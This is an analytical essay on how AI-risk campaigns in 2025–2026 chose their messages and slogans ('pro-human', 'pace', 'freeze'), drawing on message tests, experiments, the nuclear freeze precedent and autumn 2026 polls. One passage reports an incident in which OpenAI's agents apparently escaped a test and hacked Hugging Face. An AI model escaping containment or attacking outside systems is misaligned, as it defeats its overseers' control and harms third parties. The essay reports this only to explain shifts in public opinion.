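Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the public's weak response to extinction warnings. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself and take over seems unrealistic to them. They also engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three explanations come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these apply to AI.

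The first explanation relies on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death cling to their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. Seismic's results count against it. The theme of weapons of mass destruction also brings death to mind, yet it beat three others. In Seismic's focus groups, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when Raine's death was in the news, and far exceeded searches for "AI extinction". A defender could reply that the theory is about one's own death, which would answer the evidence about the teenagers but not the result on weapons, since a nuclear or biological attack threatens the listener too.

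The authors suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction. There is some reason to doubt this from a Harvard audience that heard Nate Soares speak for the book. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates of the risk also tended to become more confident in those estimates. However, people who can't bear the topic would have stayed away from the talk.

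The explanation about exponential growth is hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, in which about half of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years. Many people apparently accept that progress will be fast but may doubt that superhuman AI would kill them.

The third explanation, personal relevance, is more promising, though the best-known research behind it is about memory. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, but that doesn't prove they are more likely to act on it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the claim. Participants used an AI system to help them write stories about their own lives after a distant event. In one experiment (1,007 people), the stories were about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other (894 people),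 they were about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the writer's daily life. Comparison groups read an expert's story on the same topic or used the system to write about something unrelated.

Writing about oneself made both risks feel closer, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story. But support for policies to deal with the risk rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on attitudes to science funding was not statistically significant. A campaign can therefore make an unfamiliar danger feel personal, at least if people put in several minutes of effort, but this won't always change what they want done, and nobody has yet tried it with extinction.

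People also care about harms that don't threaten them. In the same Clearer Thinking survey, 43 percent of participants worried more about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives, and 2.4 percent worried more about themselves. In Seismic's test, people without children ranked the messages about children second. Perhaps people care about a harm only if they can easily picture it, whoever it happens to.

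Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, since it threatens everyone and yet inspired mass movements. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, as having moved the public. They answer that nuclear war wasn't abstract in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki at school and many millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

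This answer works better for Europe than for the United States, where the film was first shown. Most Americans alive in 1983 had been born after the war, and few of the rest had lived in a bombed city. If photographs and a film were enough for them, direct experience isn't necessary, and AI campaigners could also hope to find an image or event that makes their warning believable. The answer also deals only with personal reference, and doesn't explain why people who supposedly avoid reminders of death would watch a film about their own annihilation and then demand action.

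### From one sentence to a whole article

Unlike MaxDiff, which compares messages with one another, a randomised experiment can compare a message with no message. Bingaman and colleagues ran one in 2020 on their sentence about the end of humanity, which they called a "Pandora's box" frame. This warning had no detectable effect by itself. People who read both the warning and a hopeful sentence averaged 2.55 on the scale from 0 to 4, almost the same as the 2.50 of people who read neither. The researchers cited work on nanotechnology suggesting that frames work better when they describe specific risks to individuals instead of broad risks to society.

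An American experiment with about 3,000 people in May 2024 used longer messages. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about AI's benefits, another read an equally long one about its risks, and a third read no article. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. The one on risks warned, for example, that students might never learn to write well.

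The effects were much larger than in 2020. On seven-point scales, the article on risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and made expectations about AI's impact 0.80 points more negative. The article on benefits raised support by 0.24 points and made expectations 0.40 points more positive. Support for federal regulation rose by only 0.21 points among those who read about risks. People who turn against a technology don't seem to become equally keen to regulate it, though support for regulation may already have been too high to rise much.

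These figures may be somewhat inflated. The researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this rule to the group that had no article to read. That left 829 and 877 people in the two article groups and 1,330 in the third. The article groups therefore lost their least patient members, who may have had different views on AI. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the rule applied to both groups, whose support for developing AI differed by 0.91 points.

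The 2024 article was about twenty times as long as the 2020 sentence and covered several harms at once, so its length or the number of arguments could explain the difference in their effects. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction also changed how readers saw AI, so the evidence doesn't show that everyday harms persuade people and extinction doesn't.

### From opinions to signatures

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, gave survey respondents a chance to act on their opinions as well as state them. In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious politician's statement that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and that workers needed protection. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none. The researchers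 then offered respondents three real petitions on Change.org, each matching one of the statements.

Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points. It didn't significantly raise willingness to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced statements each lowered that willingness by about 3 points. About two months later, a follow-up survey of 2,991 of the participants found no remaining differences in the policies they wanted.

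About 43 percent of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did. The link came at the end of the survey and led to another website, and this inconvenience may explain part of the gap. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so their comparison of the statements relies on what people said they would do.

Jobs were Seismic's winning theme, so this result casts some doubt on its advice. One possible reason is that many people already believed the message, since two-thirds of those who read no statement expected AI to reduce employment. Seismic's focus groups suggest another reason. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

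*How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025), by the director of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who join campaigns. To compare how strongly different AI harms motivate people, the organisation ran a trial in March 2026 that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about AI harms and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the resulting index as 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for human extinction.

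The index seems to set the top harm at 100, so the score of 14 doesn't mean 14 percent of readers were willing to act. According to the essay, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which harm led people to sign.

Even so, the British trial makes Seismic's main result more believable. Two organisations used different methods in different countries, and extinction came last both times. Their results agree less on what should replace it. Environmental harm won easily in Britain, but Seismic hadn't tested it. Harm to relationships did poorly in Britain, while messages about children did well in America. The essay suggests that relationships might have scored higher if the text had mentioned children, which is plausible but untested.

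The essay also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing is much easier than marching, so the numbers aren't comparable. The petitioners also had a specific decision to oppose and local officials who could reverse it. An extinction campaign with an equally winnable demand might do better than one would expect from its theme alone.

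The wording that changes the most minds may not produce the most action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which AI models tried to persuade participants through conversation. The models raised the signing of real petitions by as much as 19.7 percentage points and also influenced attitudes, but there was no sign that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. Supplying information helped to change attitudes, but there was no evidence that it increased action. A conversation is very different from a slogan, so slogans won't have effects of the same size. But if the lack of correlation also holds for slogans, most of the surveys that campaigns commission are a poor guide to which wording will produce action.

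### Warnings from company heads and a real incident

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, suggests that people may dismiss catastrophic risk mainly because they don't believe in it. Engagious held dial-test focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July 2026, and again in August. The script started with current problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with six proposals for regulation.

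The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its section on catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. Engagious doesn't report whether the conservatives shared the objection that critics made to the company heads' signatures in 2023.

Between the two rounds, the full extent of the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, became public. Engagious replaced the company heads' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Both liberals and conservatives now found the catastrophic risks plausible.

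Participants responded to the account by naming films and series, including *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*. They seem to have used these to understand something they now believed had happened, although campaigners often fear that such comparisons make a warning sound silly. The new script had encouraged the comparisons with an open admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction.

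That admission is one reason for caution, because Engagious changed several things at once. It also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. The earlier claim hadn't impressed participants who used AI and felt no dumber. The groups were small, and participants were not randomly assigned to the July or August script. The incident is the most likely cause of the change, given how participants talked about it, but the size of its effect is unknown. A hacked website is also far less serious than human extinction, so the account may have convinced people that AI can escape control without convincing them that it could kill everyone.

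Participants in July supported the six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men feared that China wouldn't restrain itself if America did, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. None of the six proposals was a ban or a pause, so the results can't show whether people would accept one without believing in catastrophe.

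### The case for leading with everyday harms

Seismic bases its advice on a political argument as well as its message test. In its survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, AI ranked well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that lobbyists and officials decide policy on subjects the public ignores, so campaigners must first make AI a bigger public concern. They expect everyday harms to do this because people already care about them. Laws passed in response, such as mandatory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, could later help control catastrophic risks too. Seismic compares this approach to environmentalism, which combined separate worries about air, wildlife and energy into one cause.

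The weakest part of the argument is the step from a law about everyday harms to a law about catastrophe. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers a British precedent. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father's campaign against harmful content on social media helped to bring about the Online Safety Act, which ministers have since extended to AI chatbots. The example shows that a law can come to cover much more than the harm that inspired it. But a company can protect children from its chatbot while it continues to train more powerful models, and a parent who wanted that protection may have no interest in stopping the training.

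The Seismic paper acknowledges that the plan could stall at age limits or content warnings. The experiment by Battiston and colleagues gives another reason for doubt, because concern about a harm doesn't automatically turn into support for a particular remedy. People who read about job losses were more likely to want politicians to act, but their support for stricter rules on technology companies rose only slightly, and by about as much as among people who read the optimistic statement.

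Everyday harms are also easier for opponents to dispute than extinction risk, because a company can promise cleaner energy or new jobs but has no comparable good news about extinction. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave some of their 2,142 American participants a positive account of AI's effects on the environment, and those participants became less supportive of regulation.

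How campaigners describe a harm may matter as much as which harm they choose. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises against stories of inevitable harm and recommends explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. The advice draws on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans between 2022 and 2024, according to the institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The institute was mainly interested in reducing bias, not preventing catastrophe, but its advice applies as much to warnings that AI will certainly take workers' jobs as to warnings that it will certainly kill them.

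Campaigns can lead with everyday harms and still warn about extinction. Engagious recommends starting with present problems, then describing a real incident, and only then warning of future catastrophe, so that listeners have a reason to believe the warning. Even the Effective Altruism Forum essay favors keeping the extinction argument for some audiences. It credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with using that argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures.

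## “Pro-human”, “pace” and “freeze”: the names of 2026

A campaign about jobs, children and extinction needs a name that fits all three. "Ban superintelligence" fits extinction much better than it fits jobs or children. In March 2026 campaigners tried "pro-human". People who worked at AI companies then began asking governments to "pace" AI development, and in the autumn some of the campaigners tried "freeze".

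### "Pro-human"

In early January, about 90 people, including church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives, met in a New Orleans hotel at the invitation of AI safety advocates. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), which reposts a news report, nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The Future of Life Institute published the result on 4 March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

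Its 33 principles include labels on AI-generated content, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. One principle repeats, almost word for word, the institute's October 2025 demand for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence, and the word "extinction" doesn't appear anywhere in the text.

"Pro-human" refers to what its supporters want to defend, while "killer robots" and "superintelligence" refer to what campaigners oppose. It works like "pro-life" and "pro-choice" in the American abortion debate, where each side takes its name from a value few people reject and so implies that its opponents reject it. The declaration describes the other side as running a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs. A union member, a parent and someone who fears that AI will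 supplant humanity can all object to being replaced, though they mean different things by "replaced".

The first supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America, according to Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, the institute's press release. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, and so did Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, who had argued in 2023 that the companies controlling AI were a bigger danger than the machines. The declaration now has 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations. (The published list repeats several names and includes many small businesses, so the unions and churches on it are more informative than the total.)

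One of the individuals is Mustafa Suleyman, who set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft in late 2025 and calls its goal "humanist superintelligence". A company can call almost anything pro-human, which makes the term easier to use in marketing than "killer robot".

Some organisations endorsed less than the whole text. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, supports "the spirit" of the principles. Its own statement repeats the declaration's five headings but none of the 33 items, and adds eight policies, beginning with labour rights and collective bargaining. Its support is therefore weak evidence that unions want to prohibit superintelligence.

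The institute released a poll of 1,004 likely voters alongside the declaration. Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that 80 percent preferred a statement in which AI serves people, humans stay in charge, children and privacy are protected, and companies answer for harm. Ten percent preferred one in which AI moves fast, markets decide what works, and developers avoid "heavy rules". Because the first statement combines so many popular ideas, the result can't show which of them people wanted. It also can't show how they would react to the name "pro-human".

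The questions about single principles are more useful. Sixty-nine percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence on the declaration's terms and 9 percent disagreed. That is a large majority, but the lowest agreement for any single principle in the institute's summary. The highest was 85 percent, for humans having the authority and capacity to override AI systems. The broad name therefore brings in supporters for a demand somewhat less popular than the rest of the package.

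The institute also used the word in advertising. Its "Protect What's Human" campaign, with a budget of up to $8 million, began in February and was running in five states by March. The organisers told The National (2026) that the campaign was "pro-human" when asked whether it was hostile to technology.

### Humans First

The name "Humans First" came from Joe Allen, who covered AI for Steve Bannon's programme War Room and was using the phrase to describe his own beliefs by May 2025. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Allen thought warnings of collective ruin were exaggerated but compelling enough to start a social movement. He discussed the idea with leaders of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement in 2023. The center helped set up the group and lent it money. Humans First launched in March 2026 with one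 coalition for the left and another for the right.

This arrangement lasted about a month. In April Humans First relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" who wanted an "America First AI policy". Its new chair was Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party leader who had helped organise the Trump rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that left and right work differently and that "our lexicon is different". According to Transformer, attacks by pro-industry conservatives, some of whom the president listens to, played a significant part in the change. Allen left because he wanted a group outside party politics.

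Bannon and Ralph Nader had both signed the same list under the "pro-human" label, but signing takes a few minutes, while members of an organisation have to keep working together. Each side's supporters also have to trust the people they work with, and Kremer said that official ties between two partisan groups can make that trust hard to build.

The conservative group's vocabulary soon narrowed. In May more than 60 Trump supporters, calling themselves "committed America First leaders", signed its letter asking the president to have the most powerful models examined before release. By October its platform included export controls and visa restrictions, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). Progressives who liked the name "Humans First" in March might not have associated it with visa policy.

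Humans First also chose a more concrete target. Kremer announced a day of protest for 18 July against data centres "and the dangerous AI systems being built within them", according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). People can picket a data centre, and a local council can refuse to approve one. The Daily Signal ran the headline *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*.

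At one of these protests, in Kenilworth, New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people with a wide range of political views. Apart from the local organiser, none of those interviewed seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name. Some progressives had emailed the organiser beforehand because they were worried about the group's conservative links. In Kenilworth, at least, people came because of the data centre, and the organiser had to explain away the national group's reputation.

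The protesters there wanted to stop data centres, but Humans First opposes a national moratorium on them and describes itself as "pro-innovation" in what appears to be a test copy of its website.

Conservative critics called the group fake. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* attacked its branding because the group used a "leftist network" to set up protests. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports accusations that the group was an astroturf organisation, meaning one that imitates a grassroots movement on behalf of a hidden sponsor. The group's spokesman, Chris Barron, replied that winning converts was one of the "foundational building blocks" of Trump's own movement. The New Republic's *IT’S A GOOD THING* similarly called the handover to conservatives "coalition-building, not deceit".

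The critics are right about the group's origins. By this summer the group still hadn't repaid the center's loan, and Kremer wouldn't say how large the loan was. But the residents of Kenilworth were already fighting their data centre at council meetings, so "astroturf" describes them poorly.

### "Pace"

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also used the word in an essay on 12 September, writing that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported his call. Of these three, only Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for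 a pause.

"Pace" implies that AI will keep advancing but leaves open how fast, just as a runner who paces herself slows down in order to finish the race. An engineer can therefore ask for it without implying that nobody should be doing the engineer's job, which a call to "ban" or "stop" AI would imply.

Amodei was more specific in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, but a company that produced two such models a year would spend four to six months of it waiting, close to the six months that the 2023 letter asked for. During those waits, the company could still use the new model for anything except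 helping to build the next one.

Campaigners often replaced the insiders' mild word with a stronger one. WeMove Europe's August petition, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), says that the people building AI have asked governments to slow the race down, then calls this "asking for a break", and finally asks the European Union to lead efforts towards a "temporary pause". In September, the digital rights group Fight for the Future also described the company heads as calling for a "pause", in a statement that Common Dreams carried as *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026).

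The organisers of the October walkout went further and printed Amodei's sentence about slowing the pace on a page headed "FREEZE AI NOW!" The page does not mention that he opposes even a pause. The quotation helps the organisers by showing that the head of a leading company thinks development is too fast, but it does not support a freeze.

### "Freeze" and the October walkout

Irreplaceable, the group behind the walkout, launched in August 2026. Its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). At first it promised supporters "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", but by October its main demand was a freeze.

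In the weeks in between, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced their bill, Amodei published his first essay, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Any of these events could have made "slowdown" seem too weak, especially once a chief executive was asking for one.

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* combines the risk of extinction with everyday harms. It begins with warnings from people inside AI companies, including an OpenAI researcher who thinks AI "might kill everyone". A slogan then lists what people will not give up for AI profit: "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives". The organisers also accuse the same companies of stealing work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and surveilling communities.

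This order puts catastrophe first, the reverse of what Seismic and Engagious advised. It may still suit the audience, because most of the walkout's partners lean left, and the liberals in Engagious's focus groups were more receptive to warnings from company heads. The first 18 partners included the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen, National Nurses United and Food & Water Watch, along with newer groups that focus on AI, such as Evitable and Stop the AI Race. Irreplaceable later listed 22 partners.

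The word "freeze" does not match the list of harms. A rent freeze keeps the rent where it is, and a freeze on AI development would leave existing AI in use. If today's systems are already destroying jobs and helping to watch communities, they could go on doing so. A freeze would address the danger from more powerful systems, and perhaps some of the demand for new data centres. Someone who joined because a chatbot took over their work would also need another policy.

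The walkout took place on 20 October. KQED counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco and reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses. If all the rallies were that size, about 1,200 people took part, but some were probably larger. The number of places shows that the partners could organise across the country at short notice, but not how many people the word "freeze" attracted. Some of the signs in San Francisco were about water and data centres.

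KQED called the demand a "pause". An invitation to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), said that the walkout would demand a pause until there was a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. This is close to what PauseAI wants. Its volunteers in Britain were still using the older name, including for a march in London in November, and Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes their demand as a halt to developing artificial general intelligence until effective regulation exists. "Pause" and "freeze" therefore cover similar policies, but "freeze" also has a historical association.

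### Randall Forsberg's two-sided demand

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop all further testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and of the missiles and aircraft that deliver them. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) tells the story as a model for campaigners against AI.

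Forsberg thought earlier campaigns had failed to attract most of the public because they opposed one weapon at a time. To argue against a missile, people had to learn about its range and accuracy and compare numbers of warheads. Such campaigns also asked their own country to give something up while the other side did nothing. A freeze avoided both problems because anyone could understand "stop", and a voter who distrusted Moscow could still support it, since Moscow would have to stop too. She predicted "overwhelming popular support".

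That November, local peace activists first tested the idea with voters by putting a freeze proposal on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. The activists included Randy Kehler, who had resisted the draft during the Vietnam War. The proposal won 59 percent of the vote. Lovely says Ronald Reagan carried the same districts that day. Similar proposals then passed almost everywhere they appeared, in votes covering about a third of the American electorate. On 12 June 1982 an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York, the largest protest in American history up to then.

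These results fit Forsberg's theory, but nobody put a more technical proposal on the same ballots for comparison. A clumsier slogan might also have done well at the time, because Reagan's officials were talking as though the country could survive a nuclear war. One said that everybody would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around".

If many of the same people in Massachusetts voted for a freeze and for Reagan, who opposed one, their support for the freeze didn't decide their choice of president, which is less encouraging for campaigners.

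### Did the nuclear freeze change policy?

Irreplaceable's version is short. Experts called the freeze naive, a million people filled Central Park, and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink".

The two governments never agreed to a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate did not. That November the United States began deploying new missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks about them. A year later Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze. The two governments signed the treaty that eliminated those missiles in December 1987, more than five years after the march.

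Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the worldwide campaign against nuclear weapons, gives it a lot of credit. In April 1982, while the freeze was gaining support in Congress, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. In May he proposed deep cuts in long-range missiles. All of this came before the Central Park march, so the march can't have caused it, but the movement behind the march could have.

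Others emphasize later events. The political scientist Beth Fischer dates Reagan's change of course to the winter of 1983–84, after a NATO exercise apparently alarmed Soviet leaders. Reagan had also watched *The Day After* that autumn and written in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Many accounts mainly credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

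Critics of the freeze think it would have made the 1987 treaty impossible. They believe Moscow agreed to scrap its missiles because the Americans had deployed some of their own, which a freeze would have prevented. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026) revives that judgment.

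The critics' argument is hard to test, since nobody knows what Moscow would have accepted under a freeze. Wittner's evidence makes it likely that public pressure changed what Reagan said and gave him a reason to start negotiating. Irreplaceable's sentence implies much more than that, and it leaves out five years, a missile deployment and a new Soviet leader.

### From two governments to many developers

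In 1980 two governments owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons. Each could order its own factories to stop, and neither had customers waiting for new warheads. Each could count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite and detect most underground tests with seismometers, although checking on factories would have been harder. Forsberg's freeze covered testing, producing and deploying weapons, so it was fairly clear what each side had to stop.

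Companies have to obey governments, so the number of companies building AI is a smaller difference than it seems. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading work, at least at first, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

Other differences matter more. The superpowers had roughly equal arsenals, so neither would have fallen far behind by stopping. An AI freeze would require China to accept an American lead, and many Americans would worry that China was secretly closing the gap. Inspectors would also have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted uses of the same chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed a treaty that would track the chips to try to solve this problem.

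Better algorithms would also weaken an AI freeze over time, because they would let more countries and companies reach the frozen level with fewer chips. The agreement would need more members and stricter limits every year. The nuclear freeze didn't have this problem, since new research doesn't improve a warhead already in storage. Stopping production of warheads also cost the average voter nothing, and some people who wanted a balanced budget supported the nuclear freeze partly for that reason. Under an AI freeze, people who expect better AI to help them at work or cure a disease would have to give up those benefits.

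The October walkout also dropped the requirement that both sides freeze, which Forsberg considered essential. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) describes the demand as a "national freeze". Forsberg thought the public would reject a one-sided measure of this kind, and opponents can reply that China will carry on. Campaigners could fix this by asking for an agreement between the United States and China. WeMove Europe's petition, which calls its demand a pause, already includes a global treaty.

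Diaz-Maurin (2026) reports in *AI for peace* that Nobel laureates who met in Rome in July borrowed another term from nuclear campaigns, calling for "disarming" AI as well as nuclear weapons. Disarmament usually means getting rid of weapons that already exist, so it sounds like a larger demand than a freeze. The word also suggests that AI is a weapon, which would confuse people who use it for everyday tasks such as homework.

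The nuclear comparison was still in use at the end of the year. On 30 November Semafor reported a new campaign by a group seeking to freeze AI development, and Rothman responded to it in an article the next day. He described the nuclear freeze movement as the group's chosen model.

### "Doomers", "manufactured panic" and "regulatory capture"

Opponents have their own short names for the campaigners, such as "AI doomers" in Rothman's headline. The word presents fear of AI as a temperament, which lets readers dismiss the warning without considering the reasons for it. But opponents are no longer the only people who use it. Allen uses it for the safety advocates he worked with, and a programme called Doom Debates is among the organisations that signed the Pro-Human Declaration. Fight for the Future wrote in September that "doomerism" was "going mainstream".

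Campaigners have resisted "anti-AI" more firmly. After Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in November 2025, someone replying on behalf of PauseAI objected that the label misrepresented the group, which wants safety and regulation. Transformer added a note saying that not all of the groups oppose every form of AI.

A third label, "manufactured panic", concerns the protesters' sincerity. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, applied it to marches outside OpenAI and Anthropic in September, and put "protests" in quotation marks. Printed T-shirts show that somebody planned the event, which is true of nearly every march, but not that the marchers were pretending. Huck interviewed Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who has put her astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks AI could cause human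 extinction within two years, and who cries about it several times a week. She may be wrong about the danger, but it is hard to believe that she is faking.

"Doomer" and "manufactured panic" are also hard to apply to the same person, because a doomer believes the warning too strongly, while somebody who manufactures a panic may not believe it at all. Critics can apply the labels to different people, such as volunteers and donors, but then they need evidence about the donors.

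In March, the White House adviser David Sacks called Humans First "a censorship power play" during its first public meeting, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. In November he called Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can, and Amodei's company would presumably help work out the details. But the plan is for frontier laboratories, so most small firms would avoid its costs unless they tried to build the most powerful models.

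Many campaigners share Sacks's suspicion of the companies. One of the Pro-Human Declaration's principles is headed "No Regulatory Capture" and says that AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them. Sacks uses the phrase to argue against a new law, while the declaration calls for one that the companies don't write.

Fight for the Future's headline also separated the danger from the people warning about it: "don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously." A danger can be real even if a chief executive exaggerates it for profit. But the campaigners' evidence is awkward, because Irreplaceable tells people not to let chief executives decide the future of AI and then quotes two of them to show that AI is dangerous. The quotations are persuasive if they are admissions that hurt the speakers, but Sacks's point is that they may help them. Coxon's warning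 is harder to explain as self-interest, since he gave up his job at Anthropic and would gain nothing from rules that protected the company.

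## How question wording shaped the polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, while campaigners were moving from "slowdown" to "freeze", pollsters asked Americans about AI at least seven times, with results that look contradictory. According to Common Dreams, 68 percent of likely voters supported the Sanders and Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Nine days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered a Politico poll in which 48 percent wanted a pause. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated.

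Other polls asked about the speed of AI development or about priorities. They include AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and a one-page set of results called *Trump and AI* (2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) described a poll for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had targeted during his unsuccessful run for Congress in New York.

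| Poll and sponsor | Date (2026) | Sample | Question and answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Released 9 September | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First for Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks, or it should continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
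| Poll for Bores's organisation, in Gold | September | 1,502 registered voters | Speed of AI; importance of 13 issues | Half say too fast; AI ranks last |
| *Trump and AI* (no sponsor named) | 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters | Prioritise safety or innovation, or not sure | 76% safety, 12% innovation, 11% not sure |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Americans | Slow AI development or stop it | Most want to slow it, not stop it |
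| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly | 64% too quickly, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Adults | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other answers | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same poll | Adults | Require independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
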